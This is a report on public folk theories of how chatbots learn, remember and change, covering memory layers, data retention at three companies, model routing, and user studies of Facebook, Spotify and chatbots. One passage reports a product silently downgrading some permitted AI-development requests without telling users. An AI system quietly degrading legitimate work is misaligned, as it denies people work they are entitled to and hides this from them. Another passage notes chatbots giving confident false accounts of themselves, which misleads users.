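# Public Folk Theories of How Chatbots Learn, Remember and Change

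## How chatbots learn, remember and change

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a product built around a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Most users can't see how a chatbot works, so they form their own explanations. Some think it learns from whatever they type. Others think it forgets everything when they close the window, or that the company has quietly made it worse. These explanations are called folk theories. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes folk theories as intuitive, informal models, often partial and unspoken, that people use to make sense of a technology and guide how they use it. "Folk" refers to the style of explanation, so an engineer or a policymaker can also hold a folk theory alongside a technical account of the same system. A mental model is narrower. It is one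 person's picture of a system's parts and how they work together, which a researcher might study through an interview or by asking for a sketch.

A folk theory can be wrong and still lead to useful habits. Someone who believes that a chatbot gets tired in long conversations might start a new one whenever the answers get worse. The software doesn't tire, but a long conversation does fill the limited space for text that the model works from, and starting a new one clears it, so the habit may well help. Someone else might never type a client's name because they believe the chatbot "learns everything you say". That belief describes the mechanism poorly, but the precaution is sensible because company staff can read chats in some circumstances. The same belief can mislead them in other situations, such as when they try to work out what deleting a chat will achieve.

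### Training, and what happens after it

The model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. Training sets the weights. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates this with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model fills the gap more or less at random. Training adjusts the weights a little to make plausible words ("right", "around", "back") more likely, and repeats this over millions of sentences. OpenAI gets the text from the public internet, partner companies, and its users, trainers and researchers.

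A later stage turns the text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model on instructions paired with good answers, and then on people's judgements of which answers are better, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Both procedures alter the same weights that encode the model's knowledge and skills, so Lin rejects the view, held by many people, that this training adds a layer of politeness and refusals over a neutral core. Products often have separate filters, which a company can remove without retraining the model.

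After training, the weights stay fixed. A model with fixed weights is called a frozen model, and even a million recipe requests don't change it. Riemer and Peter (2025), in *AI doesn't really 'learn'*, distinguish training-time learning from run-time learning, which happens during use, and place ChatGPT in the first group. Many of the people they talk to are surprised to hear this. Chatbots add to the confusion because they often generate confident statements that they are learning systems.

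The context window, which is the text that the product gives the model, does change from one reply to the next. It holds the conversation so far, the company's standing instructions (the system prompt), and any documents, search results or notes that the product adds. The model also builds up temporary internal states while processing this text. *Learning to Remember* (2026), a survey of memory mechanisms, classes these states as short-term memory that does not necessarily persist from one interaction to another, whereas an edit to the weights can persist.

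Lin sorts a chatbot's memory into three layers. Parametric memory is what training has left in the weights, a lossy compression of the training data. Contextual memory is what is currently in the context window. External memory is everything the product keeps outside the model, including user profiles, documents and logs, some of which it later puts back into the context window. This third layer is varied, so it helps users to distinguish product memory from chat logs. Product memory means notes or past chats that the product inserts into later conversations with the same user. Chat logs are the company's stored copies of conversations, which staff may review and which may train later models. A user can often delete something from one while it remains in the other.

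Lin uses these layers to explain what is wrong with two opposite folk theories: that a chatbot is a diary that learns from every conversation, and that it retains nothing. The first confuses external memory with learning in the weights. The second extends a true statement about the weights to the whole product. Riemer and Peter's March 2025 article leans towards the second theory in places. It describes a new session as "a clean sheet every time", then adds that some products store facts about the user in a database and insert them into the prompt. By late 2026 this had become normal.

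### One sentence, followed through the system

Suppose a parent asks for lunchbox ideas and types, "My daughter is allergic to peanuts."

The sentence first enters the context window. The product resends it with each later message, so the fifth suggestion is still free of nuts. At this point, the only things processing the sentence are software, namely the model and any automated checks the company runs. The model can use the sentence as long as it stays in the window. A new chat starts without it unless another layer adds it back.

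The next place is product memory, which works differently in each of the three big products. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, as of late October 2026, ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. It might store the allergy as an explicit saved memory or in a broader summary that it keeps updating. Deleting the chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory made from it, and deleting the saved memory does not delete the chat, so the parent has to delete both. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted memory for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" button makes later mentions less likely but does not delete any source. OpenAI also warns that the summary in the settings may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

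Claude would probably not save a parent's mention of a child's allergy. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default for individual plans but leaves out "your health" and other sensitive subjects, which presumably covers a child's allergy. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* uses a gluten allergy as its example of what Claude will remember once the user turns on sensitive topics. Turning them on does not affect earlier chats. So a parent who thinks Claude remembers everything might ask for a party menu a week later and get one that doesn't account for the allergy. On a paid plan, Claude can also search old chats and might find the allergy there, but a parent would be unwise to count on it.

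The effect of deleting a conversation with Claude has also changed. In the older version of memory, deleting a conversation removed its contents from Claude's summary of the user. Anthropic moved users to a new version in 2026, in which memory entries remain after the conversation they came from is deleted, and the user has to delete them one by one or reset the memory entirely. Someone who correctly worked out the old rule and still believes it is now wrong because the system changed.

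Google turned on Gemini's memory of past chats by default when it brought the feature to Canada. The July 2026 version of Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* warns that the feature may use sensitive information from those chats. The user can stop this by deleting the chat. If the school has also sent an email about the allergy and the parent has connected Gmail to Gemini, Google requires the parent to delete every chat that mentions the allergy and disconnect Gmail.

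Samir Ahmed of OpenAI's personalization team promised in Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) that "your memories are only visible to you". That is a fair description of what other users can see, but OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to access user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, give support, deal with legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. On workplace plans for Claude, owners cannot open a colleague's individual memories, but Anthropic includes memory entries in the data that administrators can export.

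The sentence also goes into the chat logs, whatever the memory settings, and may then be used for training. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless the user opts out. A training opt-out keeps a user's future chats out of model training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says that ordinary training use depends on the user's permission. This arrangement dates from 2025, when Anthropic (2025) gave existing users until October 8 to choose. But Tom's Guide's *Your Claude chats are being used to train AI* reported that new users find the switch already turned on at sign-up. Google trains on chats while a setting called Keep Activity is on.

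The periods below apply to personal accounts. They come from OpenAI's rules of early December 2026 and, as of July 2026, from Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and from Google.

| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat that the user deletes | Gone within 30 days, except de-identified copies and those needed for security or legal reasons | Gone from storage within 30 days; up to 2 years if flagged as a policy violation | Copies that human reviewers have seen stay for up to 3 years |
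| Chat that the user leaves alone | Stays in the history | Stays in the history | Auto-deletes after 18 months by default |
| Copies for training | No fixed period | Up to 5 years, de-identified | Reviewed chats up to 3 years |
| Turning training off | Covers new conversations | Covers old and new chats, but not training runs under way or finished models | Covers future chats |
| Thumbs up or down | Whole conversation may go into training, even after an opt-out | Anthropic keeps the whole conversation for up to 5 years and may train on it | With Keep Activity off, feedback brings in the last 24 hours of chats |
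| Temporary or incognito chat | No training; a copy may remain for up to 30 days | No training, no memory | No training; kept for 72 hours |

The row on feedback is the most likely to surprise a careful user. If a parent has opted out of training at OpenAI but presses thumbs-down because ChatGPT suggested a peanut butter sandwich, the whole conversation may be used for training. At Google, deleting a conversation doesn't delete the reviewed copies, because Google has already disconnected them from the user's account to protect the parent's identity from the reviewer.

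Finally, the sentence may leave some trace in the weights. If it isn't filtered out as personal information and enters a training run, it slightly shifts numbers that countless other sentences shift too. Nobody can look up the allergy in the model. The trace lasts as long as the company uses that model, even if the user deletes the chat. Anthropic states that data remain in models it has already trained. Removing the effect of particular data from a trained model is called unlearning, and none of these products offers it as a feature.

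Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce passages from its training data word for word. OpenAI maintains that its models keep no copies of training text and do not "copy and paste" from it. According to Lin, models can reproduce snippets, particularly boilerplate and famous passages, but most of what they generate recombines patterns from many sources. OpenAI's own practice fits Lin's account better than its denial, since the company removes duplicates from its data to reduce the risk of repetition. A remark that one parent typed once seems unlikely to be memorised, though neither OpenAI nor Lin estimates the chance.

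### Whether any product now learns from use

According to the 2026 documentation for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the companies use stored chats in training runs and release the results in later models. The belief that "it learns as I talk to it" is therefore mistaken, though it would be true if a company continuously updated its model's weights from conversations. OpenAI writes that it "continuously" improves its models, which a reader could easily take for live learning, but the word refers to research, new data and successive rounds of training.

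The belief that a chatbot "learns from us" is close to literally true of Composer, a coding model from Cursor, a company that makes AI software for programmers. Cursor trains Composer on people's actual use of it and can produce a new checkpoint, or saved version of the weights, every five hours. According to Daily Dose of Data Science, which dates Cursor's account of the method to March 2026, the company puts a checkpoint into live use, aggregates users' interactions into reward signals, and trains an improved version on them. The belief that "it learned what I told it" is still doubtful, because the reward signals pool many people's behaviour, so stating a fact to Composer is not a dependable way to put that fact into its weights.

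Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* explains why other companies might hesitate to keep training deployed models. Bad or malicious input could damage the model, new training could overwrite old abilities, and developers would need ways to test and reverse each update. The commentary predicts that weight-level learning will arrive first in busy, valuable services with clear feedback. Coding fits that description better than small talk does, because programs either run or fail. Cursor's example suggests that anyone correcting this folk theory should name the product and the date, and a general chatbot may have made the same change without much publicity.

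### How one person's chat can reach another person

Cross-user influence is any route by which one user's conversation affects what another user sees. Riemer and Peter point out that a user cannot correct a chatbot's error and expect it to give other people the corrected answer. This is true of the frozen model in use today, but it is too strong over months, because conversations can affect other users through later training. That influence is mostly diffuse. For example, Google's reviewers write better responses to a sample of chats, and Google uses them to help its models respond better to everyone. A particular sentence could pass from one user to another through training only if the model memorised it.

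The other routes don't involve learning. People share chats by link, and anyone with the link can read what the parent typed. Anthropic's *Conversation management* help collection and Google's notice both cover public links. With Canvas, a Gemini feature for making small apps, anyone with the public link can also view and edit the data saved in the app. If somebody posts a chat openly on the web, OpenAI might train on it despite a training opt-out, because it trains on publicly available pages.

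Account and software problems can also expose one person's information to another. A thief may have the password, or a family may share one login, so that the father's question about cakes brings up the mother's note about peanuts from their shared product memory. A bug could attach one customer's stored history to another customer's session. Any of this can look like a model repeating what it learned from a stranger, even though the weights were not involved.

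In a shared workspace, the employer has access that private users of the same chatbot don't have to consider. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, Anthropic includes incognito chats in the organisation's data exports, although these chats never appear in the employee's own history. People who expect "incognito" to work as it does in a web browser may be half right, because a browser's private window doesn't hide much from an employer either.

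### Why a chatbot seems to change

A chatbot's answers can vary even when nothing about it has changed. The model picks each next word partly at random from several plausible ones, so the same question may get different answers on different occasions, as OpenAI notes. One bad answer after ten good ones is therefore weak evidence that the chatbot has changed.

The simplest of the real causes is a new version. The company trains new weights and offers them alongside the old model or in place of it. Sometimes it withdraws the old model, as Anthropic did when it removed Claude Haiku 4.5 from the model selector. This report calls it a silent change when a company alters a service without announcing it and keeps the same product or model name. A silent change need not involve new weights. The company can rewrite the system prompt or adjust how the product samples words from the model's predictions.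 Lin attributes the familiar cautious "assistant voice" partly to such defaults, which are not intrinsic to the model.

Another cause is routing, in which the product sends a request to a different model from the one the user chose. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes how this works in Opus 5 and 5.5. Automated classifiers check each request for risky content, in areas such as cyberattacks and, for Opus 5.5, some kinds of biology. If one flags a request, Claude reruns it on a less capable model, and the conversation stays on that model until the user switches back. The classifiers also check memory, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger the switch. Claude shows a notice and labels the answer with the name of the model that produced it. The notice and label are an example of a disclosure design, meaning a notice,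 control, explanation or record that lets users know what a product does.

The folk theory that "they are secretly giving me a weaker model" can sound paranoid, but it was briefly correct for a narrow group of users. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A 319-page safety document disclosed that the product would downgrade some requests about advanced AI development without telling the user. Researchers objected, and within days Anthropic apologised and promised to make every such switch visible. The company said the restriction did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine-learning work, so the episode offers little support for blaming a secret downgrade for that week's poor answers to everyday requests, such as planning a holiday.

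Default settings also change a chatbot's behaviour, and so does product memory as it fills up. When Google launched Personal Intelligence, which draws on a user's other Google apps, it reset existing connections to Workspace and Photos, so people who had relied on them found them gone. Axios reports that the developer Simon Willison asked ChatGPT to dress his dog in a pelican costume and got a picture with an added "Half Moon Bay" sign, because he had mentioned the place in an earlier chat. Willison complained that his sillier experiments might affect his work, which is a reasonable worry in a product with memory.

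Serving faults are errors in the software or hardware that runs the model. They can make the chatbot produce garbled or poorer text even when the company is using the right weights and system prompt, perhaps only for users whose requests reach the faulty machines. Those users would be right that the chatbot had got worse, but they might wrongly attribute the change to retraining.

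## What people believed about earlier algorithms

Almost a decade before ChatGPT came out, researchers were asking people how they thought social media worked. Much of the early research looked at Facebook's News Feed, the list of posts that users see when they open the site. An algorithm picks these posts from everything that a user's friends and followed pages publish. The feed gives no sign that posts have been left out, so someone can read it every day for years and assume they are seeing everything.

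### Users who didn't know about the filter

Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users in and around Champaign, Illinois. They recruited by quota so that the group would roughly match the US population in gender, age, ethnicity and income. According to the website Social Science Space, the sessions ran from April to November 2013. The interviewers asked each person to imagine that a friend called Sarah had posted a story for all her friends to see, and to say whether it would appear in their feed. Twenty-five of the 40 (62.5%) didn't know that Facebook filtered anything and expected to see the story. When they missed a post, they assumed they had scrolled too fast or hadn't logged in often enough.

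The researchers then showed everyone FeedVis, a tool they had built that put all the recent posts by a participant's friends in one column and the ones Facebook had shown in another. Many of the 25 participants were astonished at the length of the first column. Seven had assumed that the missing friends didn't post, and one had thought that a friend with family problems had deactivated her account. Facebook's ranking had hidden a friend's posts from the participant quoted in the paper's title, and she had taken the silence as a sign that the two of them weren't close. Nothing in her feed would have corrected that impression.

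Of the 15 people who knew about the filter, 12 had noticed that some friends appeared far more than others. Seven had reasoned that there was too much on Facebook for anyone to see it all. Only three had learned of it from other people or the news. Everyone who used Facebook more than 20 times a day knew. So did all seven people who managed a page or group, where Facebook shows managers how many people each post reaches. None of the six people who had never adjusted their feed settings knew. Years of membership and number of friends made no noticeable difference, and Eslami and colleagues conclude that people learn little from mere exposure. That seems plausible, but people who already suspect a filter may also be more likely to look for the settings.

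Two to six months later, 30 of the 40 participants answered a follow-up email. Twenty-one said they had started trying to influence what they saw, mostly through the settings or by interacting differently with friends. Most were at least as satisfied with the feed as before, though one woman had left Facebook because she felt it had lied to her. The study had no comparison group, so it's hard to separate the effect of learning about the algorithm from that of spending up to three hours discussing Facebook with researchers.

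Rader and Gray published a survey in the same year. They asked Facebook users whether the feed showed every post their friends created, and let them answer in their own words. Alvarado, Heuer and colleagues (2020), in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, list the six beliefs that Rader and Gray found in the answers:

- Passive consumption: Facebook doesn't select posts at all.
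- Producer privacy: friends choose who can see their posts.
- Consumer preferences: the feed won't show what users want unless they step in.
- Missed posts: the feed is to blame when particular posts don't appear.
- Violating expectations: something about the pattern of posts looks wrong.
- Speculating about the algorithm: software is filtering the posts.

Producer privacy is sometimes the right explanation, since people on Facebook can limit who sees a post. The last three are closer to stages of suspicion than to rival theories, because a user can notice an odd pattern without any idea what caused it.

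According to IntoTheMinds' *Facebook: how do people perceive NewsFeed curation algorithm*, 73% of Rader and Gray's respondents thought that some posts were hidden from them. Only 20% speculated about an algorithm, fewer than the 37.5% in Illinois who knew about the filter, so the two results may not contradict each other. The survey also asked whether the feed shows "every" post, which may have led respondents to doubt that it does.

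Knowing that an algorithm selected their posts didn't give people much understanding of how it worked. In a later Pew Research Center survey of American adults who use Facebook, 53% said they did not understand why the feed included some posts and not others. Only 38% of users aged 50 and over felt they understood the feed well, compared with 59% of those under 30.

### Ten theories of one feed

The Illinois sessions led to a second paper, *First I “like” it, then I hide it* (2016), about how the 40 participants thought the algorithm worked. The researchers gave some of them an interface with "seams" (visible hints about what the automation was doing) and found that they could quickly come up with theories. Quartz's *Facebook’s news feed algorithm is so mysterious* describes all ten theories.

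| Theory | What users thought affects whether a post appears |
|---|---|
| Personal Engagement | How much the user interacts with the friend who posted it |
| Global Popularity | How many people like it or comment on it |
| Format | Whether it is text, a photo or a video |
| Narcissus | How much the friend has in common with the user, such as a rugby club |
| Original Content | Whether the friend made it or passed it on |
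| Control Panel | The user's settings and what they have hidden before |
| Loud and Quiet Friends | How often the friend posts, since heavy posters bury the rest |
| Eye of Providence | An all-seeing Facebook that can work out things like the user's politics |
| Fresh Blood | Whether the friendship is new |
| Randomness | Chance |

Several of these theories can be true at once, and some were at least partly right. The algorithm did take account of users' activity and their links to one another, as the Personal Engagement theory would predict. But when the researchers asked participants to change what their feed showed, participants used only Personal Engagement and Control Panel, the two theories that give a user something to do. Eight people couldn't think of any way to change their feed.

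According to Quartz, the paper also cites a 1986 study of home thermostats by Willett Kempton. Some people correctly thought of the thermostat as a switch that turns the heating on and off to hold a temperature. Others thought it worked like a tap, with more heat flowing the further they turned it, and in some cases they used less energy. Wrong theories about feeds were sometimes more harmful. Eslami and colleagues cite earlier research in which people blocked new mothers for posting too many baby photos, when the photos filled the feed because they were popular with other users. The same paper mentions teenagers who put product names in their posts because they believed Facebook ranked commercial keywords higher.

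In Pew's survey, only 14% thought ordinary users had a lot of control over the feed, and 28% thought they had none. Around a third had tried to influence it (46% of users under 50, but only 19% of those 65 and older). Of those who tried, 70% had liked, shared or commented on certain kinds of content. Feeling in control is not good evidence of having control. *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) cites a study in which placebo controls made people more satisfied with their feed.

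### Where theories come from and how they spread

DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues interviewed 28 people aged 19 to 25 about Facebook, Twitter or Instagram for *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018). The interviewer wrote on a card each factor a participant mentioned, then asked the participant to arrange the cards to show how the platform decided who saw their posts. In a second round, the interviewer added cards for factors from earlier research, such as location or trending topics, and participants could use or ignore them.

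Twenty-five of the 28 participants drew on what they had seen on the platform. An exchange student from Singapore rejected the location card because her Instagram feed didn't favour the friends she had made in America. Another participant inferred that Facebook ranked posts by content because it had a button for seeing less of certain content. Half of the group combined such observations with what friends or the media had told them. Those who relied only on the platform all had above-average internet skills for the group, and those who relied only on outside sources were all below average.

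The researchers classed 17 people's theories as malleable and eight as rigid, and could not classify the other three. One participant stated a theory as fact, then downgraded it to a guess when challenged. Another, who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of the system, tripled the number of factors in the second round. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to correct a folk theory, although some participants may have used the new cards only because the interviewer had provided them. People with rigid theories tended to trust their own observations, build elaborate inferences on them, and take little influence from outside.

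Algorithmic gossip is talk about how an algorithm works that spreads from user to user. One study participant had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected the Facebook feed, and felt sure of it after her boyfriend, who had read it in a Reddit post, said the same. The theory was probably right, but his agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the Reddit poster may have been guessing too. Gossip can also be about changes that never happen. In 2016, BuzzFeed News reported that Twitter would replace its chronological timeline with an algorithmic one. Many users protested under the hashtag #RIPTwitter, but Twitter did not make the changes described in the report.

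Fan communities go further and test the gossip together. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a two-year study of 43 organisers from 12 Chinese fan clubs, who direct large numbers of fans to like, comment on and replay videos to make their idol more visible. The organisers collect rival clubs' published tutorials, adapt them and see what happens, which they call "decoding" the algorithm. On YouTube, for instance, Chinese organisers believe the site counts only three to five views a day from a logged-in user, so they tell fans who replay a video many times to log out. International clubs, whose members watch less, tell them to stay logged in so that every view counts.

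People's tests of their theories about algorithms are often weak. One fan organiser heard from a fan working at Sina, which runs the social network Weibo, that a topic is more likely to trend if people interact with the post at the top of it. She had her followers try this, the topic trended for about two hours, and she announced that the method worked. It may have worked, but so much activity might have made the topic trend anyway. On the video site BiliBili, fans had heard that a video needed 100,000 plays in 24 hours to make the trending list. Some videos made the list with fewer plays, and others passed that mark without making it. The organisers could not find the rule, so they asked fans to keep experimenting.

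Still, fans did affect the rankings. Weibo created a separate trending list for entertainment in December 2020 after fan clubs repeatedly manipulated the main one, and the South Korean music service Melon stopped counting muted plays in 2023. A theory that works can become outdated because the company changes the system in response.

### Training Spotify

Some folk theories are metaphors for the whole system. In *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people. They then looked for groups of metaphors that tended to go together in a sample of 1,547 people and repeated the analysis with another 1,597.

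The closest forerunner of the belief that "the chatbot learns from me" comes from a smaller study of Spotify users in Costa Rica, *Folk theories of algorithmic recommendations on Spotify* (Siles, Segura-Castillo and colleagues, 2020). The study used interviews with 30 users and focus groups with 22 others, who were asked to draw how Spotify chose music for them. Most participants were heavy users with a university education, so they had probably thought about the matter more than most people.

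Some users pictured Spotify as a person who watched them. They drew it with eyes, legs and sometimes a smile, and called it a "buddy", a stalker or an annoying dude. They thought Spotify worked by comparing them with similar people, and they accepted the surveillance because it brought them good recommendations. One woman, though, remarked that "he" wanted to be friends because he was making money.

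Others pictured a machine that users train. They drew boxes and circles, and talked about feedback. Rubén, an electrical engineering student, said that each song he liked gave Spotify positive feedback and made it more precise. Juliana, a 45-year-old doctoral student, said she trained streaming services by deleting songs she didn't want. The researchers compare her description to pet training. In this view, Spotify starts with songs it could offer anybody and gradually narrows them to one person's taste. *Wrap your head around it* describes Brazilian users who go further, shaping their listening to get the result they want from Spotify Wrapped, the app's yearly summary of what each user has played.

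People moved between the two views. When someone described Spotify as a social being, an engineering student who saw it as a machine asked if they were an arts major. But the researchers also met engineers who personified Spotify and artists who didn't.

For recommendation systems, both views are partly right. Alvarado and colleagues give a 2010 description of YouTube's system, which treated two videos as related if the same people watched both within 24 hours. It then used each person's ratings and viewing to choose among the related videos. So viewers and strangers both helped to train each viewer's recommendations. Alvarado and colleagues interviewed 18 middle-aged viewers in Belgium, Costa Rica and Germany, who roughly understood this. None had a computing background, but between them they identified four influences on what they saw: themselves, other users, the algorithm and the company.

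### Voice assistants, sensors and self-learning AI

People know when a voice assistant is in the room, but they have to guess what it does with the sound. Pablo, an engineer in the Spotify study, had heard that companies learn people's tastes by listening through electronic gadgets. He found this "a bit scary" but carried on as before. Children tend to take an assistant's ability to listen and talk as a sign that it can think, and younger ones have asked it what its favourite colour is.

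People also misjudge which part of a system keeps their data. Some shops have Bluetooth beacons, small transmitters that a phone can use to work out where it is. When researchers had people draw how beacons work, the most common mistake was thinking that the beacon itself collected and stored information about them. Most participants also believed that the shop owned the data. A person who worries about the beacon may overlook the app on their phone, much as a chatbot user may worry about the model and overlook the chat logs.

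In fifty German-language interviews published in 2021, people readily expected AI of any kind to learn. The interviewers found participants through their own social networks, and most participants were well educated and in their twenties. Half of them, without being asked directly how AI learns, brought up its ability to learn and improve by itself. Some saw AI as a superpower with unlimited knowledge that could predict the future. When asked what they would expect of a door or bank account with AI in it, some imagined a door that learned their habits and an account that adjusted to their spending.

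Most of these people agreed that AI learns, but they meant different things by it. One described feeding a computer a million pictures of cats until it learns what a cat looks like, which is a reasonable account of training before release. Another said that the program learns from its errors and improves itself, which sounds more like a system that keeps learning while people use it. A survey question about only whether AI learns would not distinguish between these views.

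### What carries over to chatbots

The 62.5% figure, the most famous from this research, probably doesn't apply to chatbots. Facebook users could miss the algorithm because the feed looked like a plain list of their friends' posts. ChatGPT users know that software writes the answers, but they can easily miss everything around the model, such as a note from an old chat that the product has added to the context window, or a router that has sent their question to a weaker model. Like the Facebook users, they may then blame what they can see, which here is their own prompt or the model.

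People very likely also borrow theories from other products to explain chatbots. Siles and colleagues found that people combined their experience of Netflix, Facebook and other services into a general idea of what algorithms do, then used it to explain Spotify. Someone who has spent years training Spotify has good reason to expect a chatbot to work the same way.

A chatbot will appear to confirm the theory that it learns a user's taste from feedback. Suppose a user complains that the answers are too long, and the next ones are shorter. On Spotify, a change like that would mean that the system had updated its record of the user's taste. The chatbot's answers change because the complaint is still in the context window. If product memory saves the preference, later chats will also seem to confirm the theory.

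The methods fan clubs use to influence feeds would not work the same way on a chatbot. Thousands of fans replaying a video can change what strangers see that evening, because the ranking responds to plays as they come in. If those fans all told a chatbot that their idol was the greatest singer alive, the next stranger to ask about the singer would get the same answer as before, at least until the company trained a new model.

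Chatbots also answer questions about themselves, which none of the feeds did. The Singaporean student could reason only from patterns in her feed, but a chatbot user can ask "Will you remember this?" and get a fluent answer, which may well be wrong. DeVito and colleagues distinguished what people observe on a platform from what friends or the media tell them. A chatbot's account of itself comes from the platform but reads like an explanation from a knowledgeable friend, so a user might take it as confirmation of a hunch, as the woman in their study took her boyfriend's remark.

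## Interviews, focus groups and drawings

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 people about what they typed into chatbots and what they thought happened to it. The interviews took place in July and August 2023, about eight months after ChatGPT came out. Eighteen participants used ChatGPT and one used Microsoft's Bing chat. The researchers kept the word "privacy" out of their recruitment material to avoid attracting unusually cautious people. They mostly chose people who used a chatbot at least once a week, because less experienced users in the pilot interviews had little to say. Each participant talked the interviewer through at least three past conversations, then drew on a shared screen how they thought the chatbot used their messages to write replies and to improve itself.

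Other researchers have since asked users about hotel bookings, memory and news. Their studies are small, but they record people's reasoning in a way surveys can't.

### How a reply comes about

Eight of the 19 drew what the researchers call a super searcher. One woman thought ChatGPT broke her question into keywords, looked them up in a database and combined the results into an answer. Another participant imagined rules that matched keywords to databases taken from the internet, and the Bing chat user assumed that people were involved in the replies. Four treated ChatGPT as magic that turns a message into an answer. Six described a "stochastic parrot", a nickname for a program that picks each word based on how likely it is to follow the words before it. That leaves one person unclassified.

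The parrot is the closest of the three to how a language model works. Six of the nine participants with a technical background described it, and none of the ten without one did. The other three with a technical background included a woman who attributed the replies to "some kinds of magic I don't know".

The super searcher was a poor description of ChatGPT's free version in 2023, which answered from its weights alone. It is more accurate now. Bing chat already searched the web in 2023, and ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can now all add search results to the context window. But it is still a mistake to think that chatbots only search, since the model writes the answer and also draws on what it learned in training.

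A version of the same belief turned up two years later in *Action, Ease & Personalization*, a study for the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI), a research organisation. Barchas-Lichtenstein, Mishra and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people in the United States and 26 in India in October 2025. All of them used a chatbot at least once a week and followed the news at least somewhat closely. They shared their screens and explained what they were doing as they asked a chatbot questions, then went back through their old chats.

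Many of these people said that a chatbot "thinks" or has "read" something, though some meant it only as a manner of speaking. But according to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, interviewees often assumed that the chatbot had read and understood the pages it linked to, so they took the links as a sign of accuracy and rarely opened them. One American felt no need to check a source because they could always do so. An Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library", but unlike a library, a chatbot writes its own version of the linked page, which may be wrong even when the link is good.

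### What becomes of the words people type

Zhang, Yao and colleagues found two main ideas about how ChatGPT improves. Eight people thought the system used their input to work out whether they were satisfied with its answers, and learned to give more answers like the popular ones. Some thought it stored good answers with the questions that had prompted them, to reuse when someone asked something similar. One woman pictured human reviewers marking old answers as good or bad and deciding which to reuse.

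People with this view found it hard to see how their own details could reach anyone else. One couldn't see how her zip code would be useful in a future reply. Their theory resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of answers. But the researchers point out that the model may also memorise what is in the prompt.

Ten people thought their input was training data that could shape later replies, and the researchers couldn't get a clear answer from the nineteenth. The ten disagreed about whose replies would change. Eight pictured one global model that learns from everybody, which is roughly what happens when a company trains its next model on chat logs. Two women pictured a personal model that learns only from its own user. One of them had noticed ChatGPT's answers getting much better during a conversation. The context window can explain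 this, because by the tenth message the model had nine earlier ones to work from.

The other woman hesitated to share her account because she thought someone else's questions would spoil her model's training. She also wrote short stories and worried that ChatGPT would use them as inspiration for other people. These fears are hard to reconcile, since a model that learned only from her could not pass her stories to a stranger. She may have held both without comparing them.

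Only three of the 19 brought up memorisation before the interviewer did. One of them had typed a classmate's name while using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and it had filled in the classmate's school ID. He and the researchers took this as a leak from the training data. It may have been, but Copilot also uses the files open in the editor, and one of those might have contained the ID.

The interviewer then explained memorisation to the other 16. Four were surprised and grew more worried, especially about what they had said about their feelings, their work and identifiers such as social security numbers. Three of the four said they might change what they shared. Most of the others stayed unconcerned, for several reasons:

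- Eight believed they hadn't shared anything sensitive, or that nobody could connect it with them.
- Three found the risk too abstract. Two of these held the quality-signal theory, which gives a user's words no way to come out again.
- One woman had given ChatGPT a false weight, so she didn't mind who learned it. Another thought that strangers couldn't tell her real details from invented ones.

The risk from a single remark is probably small, so staying calm may be reasonable even when the argument for it is weak, and it would be unfair to treat all of this as ignorance. The researchers didn't follow up with participants, so nobody knows whether the three who talked of changing their habits did so.

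### Where a hotel booking goes

In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people in the United States, aged 18 to 62, to book a hotel room in New York with both Gemini, which used Google Hotels, and ChatGPT, which used an Expedia add-on. Roughly half started with each chatbot. They all used the researchers' account, prompts and invented personal details, and stopped just before submitting the booking. Then they drew the route they thought the data had taken. Google renamed Bard to Gemini partway through the study, which places the interviews around February 2024.

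The drawings of Gemini differed mainly in where people put Google:

- Key player (four people): Gemini collects the user's details and actively makes the booking, exchanging data with Google as it does so.
- Medium (four people): Gemini is a window through which the user deals with Google, and Google arranges the booking.
- Representation (four people): Gemini and Google are one and the same.
- Agent (nine people): Gemini passes the details straight to Google Hotels, and the parent company doesn't appear.

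People who saw Gemini as Google trusted it as much as they trusted Google. One woman was comfortable giving it payment details because she knew the company, while a man refused because of Google's history of privacy problems. People who saw Gemini as a medium also applied their trust in Google to it, although they thought of the chatbot and the company as separate. In the key-player group, trust in Google didn't extend to Gemini. One man believed that Google had strict rules and perhaps a more secure database, but he didn't have the same confidence in the chatbot.

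For ChatGPT, all 21 participants drew an agent that passes the user's details to Expedia. These drawings leave out OpenAI, which stores the chat logs. Wang and colleagues consider all four models incomplete or inaccurate. For Gemini, the representation model probably best shows who holds the data, because Google runs the chatbot and keeps the chats.

Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five did about ChatGPT. This is surprising because people usually worry more when a second company is involved. The researchers think the Expedia icon in ChatGPT gave people a familiar name and a simple story, whereas most didn't notice the Google Hotels icon in Gemini or took it as part of Google.

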